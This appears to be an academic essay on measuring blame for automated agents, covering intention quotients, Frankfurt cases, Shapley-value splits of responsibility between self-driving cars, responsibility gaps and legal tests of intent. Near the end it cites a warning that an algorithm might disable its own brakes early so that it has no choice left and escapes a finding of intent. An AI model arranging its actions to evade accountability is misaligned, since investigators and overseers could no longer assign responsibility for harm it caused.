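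Ignorance is another excuse. Suppose the late braker was trained on dry roads and believes that braking in s3 works 95 percent of the time. Under those beliefs, its policy has a 0.05 probability of causing a collision, and braking at every opportunity would reduce this to 0.0025. Its blameworthiness is therefore about 0.05, compared with 0.76 under the true probabilities.

But not all ignorance excuses an agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident unlikely, and a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug without reading the warnings. In such cases, they would replace the agent's beliefs with those it should have had. If the late braker had access to a reliable report that the road was wet, 0.76 seems the fairer figure. The intention quotient always uses the investigator's model, so it can't account for excusable ignorance.

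The last possible excuse is that the driver tried to stop. Cano Córdoba remarks that a change of course in the last state comes too late to exonerate an agent, but doesn't define exoneration. The division of blame among decisions supports the remark. By braking in s3, the late braker avoids the last 0.20 of blame but keeps the 0.76 from its first two decisions, so it deserves credit only for the danger it could still prevent.

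However, a driver that meant to hit the pedestrian but changed its mind in s3 has the same blameworthiness, 0.76, as one that had always planned to brake there, though many people would judge them differently.

Blameworthiness depends on the probabilities before the agent acts, so the pedestrian's escape does not excuse the agent. The late braker's blameworthiness is 0.76 even in the one case in five where its braking works. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite psychological research suggesting that people judge how wrong an action was mainly by the agent's state of mind, but consider what the action caused when they decide on punishment.

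### The standard hidden in the comparison set

Cano Córdoba and colleagues make a moral judgement that also affects blame when they exclude unreasonably slow cars as an "unfair" comparison. If we exclude policies that brake in s1, so that Pmin there is 0.4, the non-braker's blameworthiness falls from 0.96 to 0.6, the late braker's from 0.76 to 0.4, and the early braker's from 0.36 to zero, because its unchanged policy now meets the standard of care.

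Adding policies has the opposite effect. If staying in the garage counts as an alternative policy, Pmin is zero. Even the driver that always brakes would then be blameworthy to degree 0.04, and every collision would be avoidable in Jiang and Naumov's strict sense.

A driver can also be more careful than the standard requires. If a driver brakes in s1 and the comparison set excludes braking there, the driver's probability of a collision is 0.04 and Pmin is 0.4, so the driver's intention quotient is −0.6. The thesis avoids negative values by requiring the set to include the driver's own policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula avoids them by keeping δ at or above zero.

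Only the lower end of the comparison set matters for blame, because Pmax cancels out when we multiply the quotient by the scope of agency. To agree on a driver's blameworthiness, people therefore need to agree only on how well it should have behaved, not on how badly it could have behaved.

Philosophers have tried to say which alternatives should count. If Kurt steals John's lunch, the fact that he could have sat down and whistled instead hardly explains why he is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Michael McKenna considers a stricter principle, which requires an alternative that was under the agent's control, was less bad than the action taken, and could reasonably have been considered by the agent. The last condition might rule out an overcautious policy or a manoeuvre that only a model checker would discover.

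Praise requires comparing the action with a different set of alternatives. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom lives. Bob could have shot Tom, so comparing what he did with everything he could have done would give him full credit for Tom's survival. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare praiseworthy actions only with a default, such as doing nothing or doing what people would normally expect.

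Waymo defended its car in Santa Monica by comparing it with a human driver. A regulator could apply a higher standard by comparing the car with the best available automated driver. We can use the model to work out what follows from each standard, but not to decide which one is right.

### When the outcome would have happened anyway

Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for something they could not have avoided. He began with a case of coercion, in which Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts purely out of fear, he is not responsible. But if he acts on his original decision, the threat does not excuse him, even if he would otherwise have given in to it. For Frankfurt, a threat excuses people only if it is why they acted.

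Jones could arguably still have defied the threat, so Frankfurt changed the example to rule this out. Black wants Jones to perform some action and watches him. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it, for instance by hypnotizing him or manipulating his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.

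Suppose that, in the crossing example, Black has secretly fitted the car with a device that disables the brakes whenever the driver is about to use them. The driver never tries to brake, so the device stays off. Pmax and Pmin are now both 1, so the scope of agency and Pπ − Pmin are both zero, and the intention quotient is undefined. Without the device, the driver would have a quotient of 1 and a blameworthiness of 0.96, although the device never affected the driver's actions.

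Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can avoid this result by using the driver's beliefs. A driver that knows nothing about the device believes braking would work, so its blameworthiness is still 0.96. That figure falls to about 0.10 if the driver thinks there is a 90 percent chance that something will disable its brakes, and to zero if it is certain of this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and compare it to voting for a candidate whom the army would install anyway, but add that a voter could hardly be certain the army would succeed.

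Frankfurt's first example counts against this answer, because the Jones who acted on his own decision knew about the threat and Frankfurt still held him responsible. We also need to be careful about whose beliefs we use. Better information makes the drunk driver more blameworthy, but telling the driver at the crossing about Black's device would remove that driver's blame. Asking what each driver should have known handles both cases, because the drunk driver could have known the risk, whereas the other driver could not have discovered the device.

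### Replacing avoidability with causation

Another reply is that responsibility depends on what an agent caused, whether or not it could have prevented the outcome. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) combines a causal condition with one about the agent's knowledge, following an earlier account by Braham and van Hees.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of Frankfurt's case, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. The poisoning is an actual cause of Smith's death because, if we hold fixed that Black did not persuade Jones, Smith would have lived without the poison. If we likewise hold fixed that the device at the crossing stayed off, Pmin in s1 returns to 0.04 and the non-braker's blameworthiness returns to 0.96.

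Some defenders of the principle reach a similar result by appealing to general abilities. A person stranded in the wilderness without a car still knows how to drive. Likewise, a device that is never activated doesn't remove the driver's general ability to brake. Critics doubt that the principle was meant to require this kind of ability.

Both replies have trouble with the case of an icy road. Suppose there is no device, but the road is so slippery that braking would have no effect. If the driver never brakes, the ice has no more influence on what happens than Black's device did, so if the device is no excuse, it is hard to see why the ice should be. A causal model can treat the two cases alike if it has a variable for whether the car slid while braking. If we hold fixed the fact that it did not slide, continuing without braking counts as a cause of the collision. In a model without this variable,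 it does not count as a cause, because braking would not have prevented the collision.

Our intuitions may also depend on whether we say the driver hit the pedestrian or failed to save them. The encyclopedia describes Bob, who sees a robbery and decides not to call the police, unaware that every phone in the city is out of order. He seems responsible for not trying to call, but not for failing to call. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza once concluded that responsibility requires an alternative for omissions but not for actions, but later withdrew the claim. An MDP can't represent this distinction, since driving on and failing to brake are the same action.

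### Describing the outcome more precisely

Defenders of the principle can also deny that the outcome was unavoidable. Jones could not have avoided doing what Black wanted, but he could have avoided doing it *on his own*. At the crossing, we could divide "hit" into collisions with the device off and collisions after it has disabled the brakes. Any driver that tries to brake avoids the first kind, so Pmin for that outcome is zero, and the non-braker's scope of agency, quotient and blameworthiness are all 1.

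Frankfurt's supporters call such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and consider them too weak to matter. If Jones had been about to decide differently, Black would have taken control of him, and it is unclear why the possibility of being controlled should make anyone responsible. Some who think these alternatives do matter reply that it may be enough for an alternative to show that Jones's actual choice was not determined in advance, even if the alternative is not something he does.

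Another reason for caution is that adding the device at the crossing raises the non-braker's blameworthiness from 0.96 to 1, because even a failed attempt to brake now counts as avoiding the outcome. Dividing outcomes too finely would also undermine the excuse of unavoidability. A driver that could not have avoided a collision could usually have had a slightly different one, for instance by sounding its horn first.

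Peter van Inwagen defended a related principle for the consequences of actions, under which people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it. In a version of Frankfurt's case, Black would have made Jones vote Republican if Jones had not done so himself. On this view, Jones may be responsible for voting Republican but not for the Republican having one more vote. The target of an intention quotient is also a state of affairs, and "hit" includes any collision, whatever its cause. A scope of agency of zero may therefore be correct for that outcome, even if the driver is responsible for driving on.

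The philosopher William Rowe offered a counterexample. You throw a switch that sends a train onto a track where a dog is tied, and the dog dies. If you had not thrown it, someone else would have. You could not have prevented the dog's death, but Rowe holds you responsible for it because you caused it.

### How does Black know?

A further objection concerns the sign Black uses to decide whether to intervene. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then something had already determined his choice, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee his decision, Jones could still have decided differently.

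Derk Pereboom designed a case to escape this dilemma. Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction, and he could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him. This might happen at any moment, but nothing determines whether it will. A device in his brain would make him cheat if it detected such a reason. None occurs to him, and he cheats without the device intervening. He seems responsible, and nothing determined his choice, but he could not have chosen honesty without first triggering the device. Critics dispute this case too.

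Anyone with a copy of a driving program's fixed policy can predict its choices, so the program faces the first half of the dilemma even without Black. Pmin measures what other policies would have achieved, but not whether this program could have followed one of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set the issue aside by assuming that agents always have choices.

Someone's view of determinism does not settle their view of Frankfurt's argument. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends the principle from a compatibilist position, which holds that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can still accept Frankfurt's conclusion.

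Fischer and Ravizza later proposed that responsibility requires "guidance control". An agent has this if the process that produced its action responds to reasons, meaning that in at least some circumstances a strong enough reason to act differently would have changed what it did. An investigator could test for this by switching off Black's device and varying the scene, much as Cano Córdoba and colleagues do when the observed trace has too little agency. On this account, a driver that never brakes for anything might be less responsible for the collision than one that brakes for lorries but not for pedestrians. The first driver is more dangerous, but it shows no response to reasons, while the second shows some.

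## How is responsibility divided when several agents act?

A Markov decision process contains only one agent. It treats anyone else who affects the outcome as part of the environment and represents their choices as fixed probabilities, as it would the chance of ice on the road. An investigator can judge one driver this way, but a crash between two self-driving cars needs a separate model for each car, and the two models may give inconsistent results.

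In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib consider two such cars approaching an icy junction at right angles. Each can brake or drive on. Braking fails to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. The cars crash unless at least one of them stops.

Suppose neither car brakes. Given what car 2 did, car 1 could have reduced the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.2, so its scope of agency is 0.8 and its intention quotient is 1. Car 2 could have reduced the probability only to 0.6, so its scope of agency is 0.4. Both cars have the same intention quotient, although car 1 could have reduced the probability of a crash by twice as much.

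If we ignore the cost of braking, multiplying agency by the quotient gives the two cars blameworthiness of 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2. But if both cars had braked, the probability of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so together they could have reduced it by only 0.88. The separate models count some of this reduction twice, because in some cases either car could have prevented the crash by braking alone.

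Separate models can also miss responsibility altogether. Imagine a narrower junction where the brakes always work but both cars have to stop to avoid a crash. If neither brakes, each has a scope of agency of zero, because braking alone would have changed nothing. Yet together they could have avoided the crash with certainty.

### Sharing out the difference

Mu and Najib therefore use a concurrent stochastic game. This resembles a Markov decision process, but several agents choose at the same time, and the probabilities of the next state depend on all their choices. If the policies of all agents but one are fixed, the game becomes a Markov decision process for the remaining agent.

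Under their test, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it belongs to a group, or coalition, whose policies guarantee the outcome, and the other members' policies would not guarantee it without the agent. At the icy junction, the crash is certain if both cars drive on but not if only one does, so both are responsible. Both are also responsible at the narrow junction, where either car can guarantee a crash by driving on.

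To measure how responsible each agent is, Mu and Najib assign a value to every coalition. Its members keep their actual policies, while everyone else does whatever makes the outcome least likely. The value is the probability of the outcome under these conditions:

| Cars that drive on | Cars that brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither | 1 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 | 0.2 |
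| Neither | Both | 0.12 |

They then divide responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the agents to the coalition one at a time, records how much each one raises the coalition's value, and averages the results over every possible order. If car 1 is added first, it raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, and car 2 then raises it to 1. If car 2 is added first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.2, and car 1 raises it to 1. The averages are

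car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2: ½ × (1 − 0.6) + ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) = 0.24.

The shares add up to 0.88. Mu and Najib call this total the attributable value, which is the actual probability of the outcome minus the lowest probability that all the agents could have achieved together. It equals the blameworthiness of a single operator controlling both cars. At the narrow junction, the attributable value is 1 and each car's share is 0.5, although neither had any agency on its own.

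An agent can also have a share of responsibility without passing the yes-or-no test, which requires certainty. If car 1 brakes and car 2 drives on, the probability of a crash is 0.2. No coalition guarantees a crash, so neither car passes the test. But car 2's share is 0.08, because it could have reduced the probability to 0.12 by braking too.

When neither car brakes, car 1 has the larger share of responsibility because it was better able to stop. Mu and Najib think ability should matter in this way. If car 2 were certain to stop when it braked, its share would rise to 0.6 and car 1's would fall to 0.4. However, if ability matters, a car can reduce its share by having worn tyres. One remedy is to start the model earlier, so that the choice of tyres counts as part of car 2's policy. If its operator could have fitted tyres that made it as likely to stop as car 1, each car's share is then 0.48.

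### Properties that hold, and some that don't

Mu and Najib prove that the division has three standard properties of the Shapley value, which make it fair in a limited sense. The shares add up to the attributable value, agents that make the same contribution to every coalition get equal shares, and an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing.

They also state three false results about outcomes that include other outcomes. One is that an agent's responsibility can't fall when the outcome is defined more broadly, provided the broader outcome is avoidable. Their own T-junction example contradicts this. A car is certain to be late if it turns left, and late with probability 0.2 if it turns right. If it turns left, its responsibility for being late is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. But its responsibility for the narrower outcome of being late *after turning left* is 1, because turning right would have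 ruled that out.

The same example shows that responsibility for either of two avoidable, mutually exclusive outcomes isn't always the sum of the responsibility for each. The car's responsibility is 1 for being late after a left turn and 0 for being late after a right turn, but 0.8 for being late after either.

Their remaining claim, that responsibility for "one outcome or the other" can't exceed this sum, fails in the following example. Suppose a left turn makes the car either late or scratched, but not both, with probability 0.5 each, while a right turn makes it both with probability 0.5 and neither otherwise. A car that turns left has no responsibility for being late and none for being scratched, since a right turn would have made each just as likely. But its responsibility for being late or scratched is 0.5.

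An agent's share depends on the differences between the values of coalitions, which may shrink even if every value rises. All three proofs wrongly assume that the share must rise if every value does. People who use these shares must first agree on how to describe the outcome, as with blameworthiness for a single agent.

### What the agents knew, and what made the difference

In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) also use the Shapley value, but distinguish what agents could knowingly have prevented from what would in fact have made a difference. They imagine ten marksmen executing a prisoner. The marksmen know that only one rifle contains a live bullet, but not which one. Only all ten together could have ensured the prisoner's survival, so each has a tenth of the "strategic" responsibility. The marksman with the live bullet has all the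 "causal" responsibility.

Causal responsibility also depends on how agents would have reacted to one another. In another example, three accident victims each need a helper. Four bystanders arrive one after another, but only the first helps. If the other three would not have helped whatever anyone else did, each of them has a third of the responsibility for the failure to save everyone. If the fourth would have followed the third's example, the third's share rises to two thirds, and the second and fourth have a sixth each.

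At the icy junction, neither car has strategic responsibility, because they could not have guaranteed avoiding a crash even if both had braked. To work out causal responsibility, we can assume chance determines in advance whether each car's brakes would work, just as it determines which rifle is loaded.

| Cars that would have stopped | Probability | Car 1's responsibility | Car 2's responsibility |
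|---|---|---|---|
| Only car 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0 |
| Only car 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 0.64 and 0.24, the same as Mu and Najib's shares. An investigator can therefore read their division as the causal responsibility to expect before finding out how slippery the road was under each car. If tests later show that only car 1 could have stopped, the causal division gives car 1 all the responsibility, while Mu and Najib's shares stay the same.

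Baier and colleagues warn against comparing their values across different models, sequences of events or types of responsibility. A share of one half shows only how an agent compares with the others in the same case.

A related method divides a change in probability among the parameters of a model instead of among agents. *Responsibility Attribution in Parameterized Markovian Models* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) describes schemes that move the parameters from their old values to their new ones and add up each parameter's effect along the way. At the junction, the parameters could be the cars' probabilities of braking. Lowering both steadily from 1 to 0 raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 1, and the method again attributes 0.64 of this 0.88 increase to car 1 and 0.24 to car 2. The method is also useful where nobody makes a choice, for example in finding which component contributed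 most to a system's higher failure rate.

### Accounting for all the blame or rewarding good behaviour

The Shapley value can assign an agent more blame for responding well to another agent's mistake. Suppose car 2 fails to give way. If car 1 carries on, they crash with probability 0.5, though they would not have crashed if car 2 had given way. If car 1 swerves onto the verge, it crashes with probability 0.4 whatever car 2 does. Swerving is the safer response to car 2's mistake, but it raises car 1's share of the blame from 0.05 to 0.20, because swerving would have been wrong if car 2 had driven properly.

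Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. They show that no method can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- The blame adds up to the total loss that the agents could have avoided together.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
- Agents that contribute nothing get no blame.
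- An agent's blame never rises when it switches to a policy that does at least as well, given what the others do.

They compare the Shapley value with two alternatives. "Marginal contribution" blames each agent for the improvement it could have made on its own, which at the junction is simply its blameworthiness. "Average participation", which they introduce, takes the improvement that each possible group could have made, divides it equally among the members who matter to the outcome, and averages over all the groups. Applied to the icy junction, the three methods give these results:

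| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Average participation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Marginal contribution always rewards better behaviour, but it can assign too much blame in total, as it does here, or none, as at the narrow junction. Average participation never assigns too much, but it leaves some of the loss unassigned. It rewards better behaviour as long as the change doesn't affect which agents matter to the outcome. In the swerving example, it lowers car 1's blame from 0.12 to 0.07.

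Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods in a simulation where one agent steered through a grid and another could override it for a penalty. The second agent planned its interventions using a model of the first, whose accuracy the researchers varied. Unlike the Shapley value, marginal contribution and average participation assigned the second agent the least blame when its model was correct and it therefore intervened optimally.

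This matters if designers use responsibility to influence behaviour. Mu and Najib propose agents that subtract a multiple of their responsibility from their rewards. They calculate an equilibrium, in which neither car would gain by changing its policy. With a multiple of 10, they find car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625. But their calculation uses a formula under which the cars never crash if neither brakes. With the original probabilities and the same rewards, car 1 always brakes and car 2 never does. Once car 1 brakes, car 2's responsibility for driving on is only 0.08, so the multiple would have to exceed 24 to make it brake.

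An investigator may also be unsure which policies the agents followed. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that this uncertainty should never increase anyone's blame. They name the principle after the jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An investigator can follow it by calculating an agent's blame under every plausible set of policies and using the lowest result. In their experiments, methods that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to this uncertainty.

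In later work, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) study how one decision affects what all the agents do afterwards. They simulate a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one case the treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82 percent if the clinician had overridden the AI at a certain step. About 46 percent of this effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest from the change in the patient's condition. They then use the Shapley value to divide the 46 percent between the clinician and the AI. These figures depend on assumptions about chance events, because different causal models can fit the same data but give different results for what would have happened.

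### When nobody could have guaranteed a better outcome

Under the strict reading of the principle of alternative possibilities, an agent is responsible only if they could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome. This often creates a responsibility gap, in which something goes wrong and no individual is responsible. According to Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, the term also commonly refers to harm caused by something that lacks moral agency, as many people think AI systems do.

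By this strict test, there is a responsibility gap at both junctions. At the icy junction, the gap is due only to chance. If both cars' brakes were perfect, each car could have guaranteed avoiding the crash, so both would be responsible. If the brakes failed just once in a hundred times, neither would be responsible, but their Shapley shares would only fall from 0.5 each to just under 0.5.

Jiang and Naumov discuss a gap with the same structure as the narrow junction. In many US states, a death row prisoner can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither is responsible, because neither alone could have guaranteed clemency.

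Having agents act in a fixed order can close some gaps, because those who act later know what the others have done. Jiang and Naumov cite "give way" signs, which help identify the driver responsible for an accident. But a fixed order doesn't help in the clemency case. If the board goes first and refuses, it couldn't have been sure of the governor's support, and the governor can no longer do anything.

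Naumov and Tao show how hard it is to avoid responsibility gaps entirely. They study decisions with two possible results, yes and no, and require someone to be responsible for whichever occurs. If everyone knows what has happened so far, only an "elected dictatorship" meets this requirement. In an elected dictatorship, every possible course of events includes a point at which one agent can guarantee either result. A university dean who can decide a question or refer it to a committee is such a dictator, and remains responsible for whatever the committee decides.

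The requirement is easier to meet if only one of the results is harmful. Suppose the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Either factory could guarantee that the fish survive, so both are responsible if the fish die, although neither could have guaranteed their death.

Another way to deal with gaps is to ask who is responsible for the gap itself, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. Suppose two factories decide in turn whether to dump waste into a river, and the waste from either is enough to kill the fish. If the first factory dumps, nobody is responsible for the deaths in the ordinary sense, since the first factory could not have stopped the second from dumping too. But if the first factory had held back, the second would have been responsible for any deaths. The first factory is therefore responsible for the gap. By the same reasoning, a clemency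 board that goes first and refuses is also responsible for the gap that follows.

With more agents, there may also be gaps at the second order and higher. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in turn, someone is always responsible at the *n*th order or below. Their model has no chance events, and the result would not hold if it did. For example, if both cars at the icy junction brake and still crash, nobody is responsible at any order, and their Shapley shares are also zero. That seems right, since neither could have done better.

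One can also hold a group responsible if its members could have prevented the harm together. Jiang and Naumov object that this diffuses responsibility, because each member can blame the others. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) likewise treats having more than one responsible agent as generally undesirable.

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, instead make it a design goal that at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome, so that if one agent makes a mistake or goes rogue, another can still prevent the harm. They prove that if any way of distributing the decisions achieves this, some distribution among just *k* agents does too, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding one. Whether shared responsibility is good therefore depends on its purpose, since it provides a backup before the harm occurs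 but may make it harder to hold anyone to account afterwards.

### Dividing a number and dividing blame

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that economists originally designed the Shapley value to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who created it. The surplus is fixed, so a larger share for one producer leaves less for the others. Moral blame doesn't seem to work this way. If two assassins shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal, each has a Shapley share of one half. With ten assassins, each share falls to a tenth, even though each assassin is hardly less guilty of murder than if he had fired alone.

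The shares also leave out much of what people consider when assigning blame. Suppose the two cars at the junction have equally good brakes and neither uses them. One is aiming for a crash, while the other has a faulty sensor that hasn't detected anyone. Their shares are equal, and would still be equal if one had right of way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure would at least treat the cars differently, because it uses each agent's beliefs.

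Mu and Najib don't claim to measure moral responsibility, which they describe as an extremely complex area with no clear consensus. They hope their framework can contribute to a formal account of moral responsibility, but don't present it as definitive. Baier and colleagues avoid the word "blameworthiness" in their work on games because they don't consider values, intent or morality, and they say their method for parameters has no moral connotation.

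There may not be a single correct way to divide causal responsibility. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which studies losses caused by AI agents in finance, cites an argument that a failure involving several agents often has several plausible attributions. At the icy junction, car 1's share ranges from 0.41 to 0.80 depending on the method, and the choice of method depends on what the number is for. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to split a repair bill, since the shares have to add up to the total cost. For training the cars to drive more safely, marginal contribution may be better because it never penalizes a car for making a crash less likely. However, it gives neither car a reason to brake first at the narrow junction.

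## Would these measures satisfy legal tests of intent?

Criminal law grades fault by what people wanted, knew or should have known when they acted. The best-known scale in the United States comes from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, wrote as a pattern for state laws. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability rules it has influenced. For the result of an action, such as a death, the grades are:

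- People act purposely if causing the result is their "conscious object".
- They act knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- They act negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk, and their failure to notice it departs grossly from reasonable care.

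Proof of a higher grade satisfies a requirement for a lower one. The Code also defines "intentionally" as "purposely". A person who drove like the hurried driver, foreseeing the collision but wanting only to save time, would therefore hit the pedestrian knowingly but not intentionally.

### Virtual certainty in English law

For murder, English law can treat a foreseen result as intended even if the defendant did not want it. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), the defendant had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if the defendant had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords substituted a manslaughter conviction because the judge's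 phrase did not clearly distinguish intention from recklessness.

In *R v Woollin*, the House of Lords approved a direction from an earlier case, *Nedrick*. Under the direction as quoted there, jurors may not infer intention unless they "feel sure" that the defendant's actions made death or serious injury a virtual certainty, "barring some unforeseen intervention", and that the defendant appreciated this. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, changed "infer" to "find".

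The threshold had moved several times before then. In *Smith* (1961), a driver killed a policeman who was clinging to his car. The Lords held that this was murder because a reasonable person would have foreseen death or serious injury as likely, and they deemed the driver to have foreseen it too. Parliament reversed the effect of this decision in 1967. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman burned down her rival's house, killing the rival's children. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction, but one required her to have foreseen serious harm as highly probable, another as probable, and the third only as a serious risk.

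Suppose a person drives like the late braker, knows the probabilities and kills the pedestrian. A foreseen probability of 0.8 might have been enough for murder under *Hyam*, but it is well short of virtual certainty, so the crime would now probably be manslaughter. Lord Steyn accepted this effect of the rule, noting that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team may escape a murder conviction, but that manslaughter can also carry a life sentence.

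Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. An investigator would therefore have to calculate the probability of serious injury, even if the pedestrian died.

It is less clear whether virtual certainty is enough on its own. Lord Steyn wrote in *Woollin* that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. But according to a case summary from the LCCSA, an association of criminal solicitors in London, an appeal court later held that *Woollin* had not laid down a substantive rule of law. On this view, foresight of a virtual certainty allows a jury to find intention but doesn't oblige it to.

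### When the act would have failed

Duff's test identifies purpose without using probabilities. Under the test, a person directly intends an outcome if the action would have been a failure without it. The father in *Woollin* would not have failed at anything if his son had been unhurt, so he did not directly intend the injury.

Duff's test also works for means that the agent dislikes. Ashton cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. Duff's test gives the same result, because the man's plan depended on corrupting the mayor. By contrast, someone who has a tooth pulled expects pain but doesn't intend it, because a painless extraction would still be a success.

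To apply the test to an algorithm, we need a standard of success, and the reward may not provide one. Suppose a driving algorithm gets a reward of 10 for arriving on time and 3 for hitting a pedestrian. If it arrives on time without hitting anyone, it gets 10 out of a possible 13, and we can't tell from the reward alone whether that counts as a failure.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent for algorithms has four conditions:

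- The agent could have acted differently. In an MDP, this means that it had more than one available action.
- The agent can detect whether the result occurs, so its observations must distinguish a collision from a safe passage.
- The agent could foresee that its action might cause the result. This depends on the transition probabilities in the agent's own model, which may differ from the investigator's.
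- The agent aims at the result. This information could come from its reward, but not from its policy alone.

If an algorithm has no values that an investigator can inspect, Ashton suggests a counterfactual version of the last condition. Under this version, the agent aims at a result if it would change its action once that action could no longer achieve the result. This is close to the test that Anscombe's remarks suggested for the three drivers that never brake.

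Under this definition, an agent can intend a result that doesn't occur, as crimes of attempt require. Cano Córdoba and colleagues' procedure analyzes only traces that end in the harm, so an investigator would have to adapt it for a hostile driver that narrowly missed. Attempts at the impossible are harder to assess. Ashton points out that, since the UK's Criminal Attempts Act of 1981, people can intend something impossible if they believe it is possible. But if a driver accelerates towards a dummy that it takes for a person, the true Pmax for hitting a person is zero, so the scope of agency is also zero and the intention quotient is undefined.

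Ashton also defines ulterior intent, which is a present commitment to doing something later in order to cause a result. The attacker in the traffic study has a policy of this kind before any pedestrian appears, because it will hit the pedestrian if it gets the chance. The *Model Penal Code* likewise counts a conditional purpose. It may be easier to prove what an algorithm would have done later than what a person would have done, because an investigator can simulate the algorithm. But Ashton warns that an algorithm might deliberately leave itself only one future option, so that it no longer had the choice that intention requires. A driver at the crossing could do this by disabling its brakes in s1, so an investigator would have to start the analysis before that decision.

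### The drivers and the grades of fault

The table compares the legal grades of intent with the intention quotient's results at the crossing. Those results use the thresholds from the traffic study and a trace that leaves out "hit". The legal column shows how a court might classify a person who behaved the same way.

| Driver | Legal grade | Verdict from the quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, never brakes | Purpose | Evidence of intention |
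| Hurried, never brakes, foresees the hit | Knowledge | Evidence of intention |
| Late braker, knows the risk | Recklessness | Not enough evidence |
| Late braker, wrongly trusts its brakes | Negligence, if it should have known better | Not enough evidence |
| Early braker, knows the risk | Recklessness or no fault, depending on the standard of care | Evidence of non-intention |
| Always brakes | No fault | Evidence of non-intention |

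Purpose depends on what the driver values, so an MDP needs a reward to express it. Knowledge is easier to establish because it requires only the driver's policy and evidence that the driver predicted the collision. Ashton thinks this matters in practice because algorithms are more likely to cause harm as a side effect than as a goal.

However, a driver can know that a collision is almost certain and still have a low quotient. If braking in s3 failed 99 times in 100, a driver that braked there would have a quotient of zero. This driver would not count as intending the collision under the English direction, which covers only what was virtually certain *as a result of* the defendant's actions.

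In one of Ashton's examples, a father throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury but that the fire would kill the child. Ashton reports a proposal that people should not count as obliquely intending a result they act to avoid. If the target is "death or grievous injury", the father could not have avoided it, so his scope of agency is zero. If the target is "injury from a fall", his scope of agency and his quotient are both 1. The investigator therefore has to choose a description that captures what the father was trying to prevent.

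The timing of the decision also matters. A driver that plans in s1 never to brake can already foresee that a collision is certain, whereas one that makes a new decision in each state makes the collision certain only by driving on in s3. If the late braker was reckless, it must have been so in s1 or s2, since in s3 it does the best it can.

Recklessness and negligence both require a standard of conduct. In an MDP, the nearest equivalent is the lowest probability of harm that a reasonable policy would achieve, so the court would have to make the moral judgement of which policies belong in the comparison set. If a law-abiding driver would not brake in s1, the early braker meets the standard. Only recklessness also requires the driver to be aware of the risk. The late braker that trained on dry roads underestimates the danger, so it doesn't consciously disregard a risk of 0.8, but it may be negligent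 if a reasonable driver would have noticed that the road was wet.

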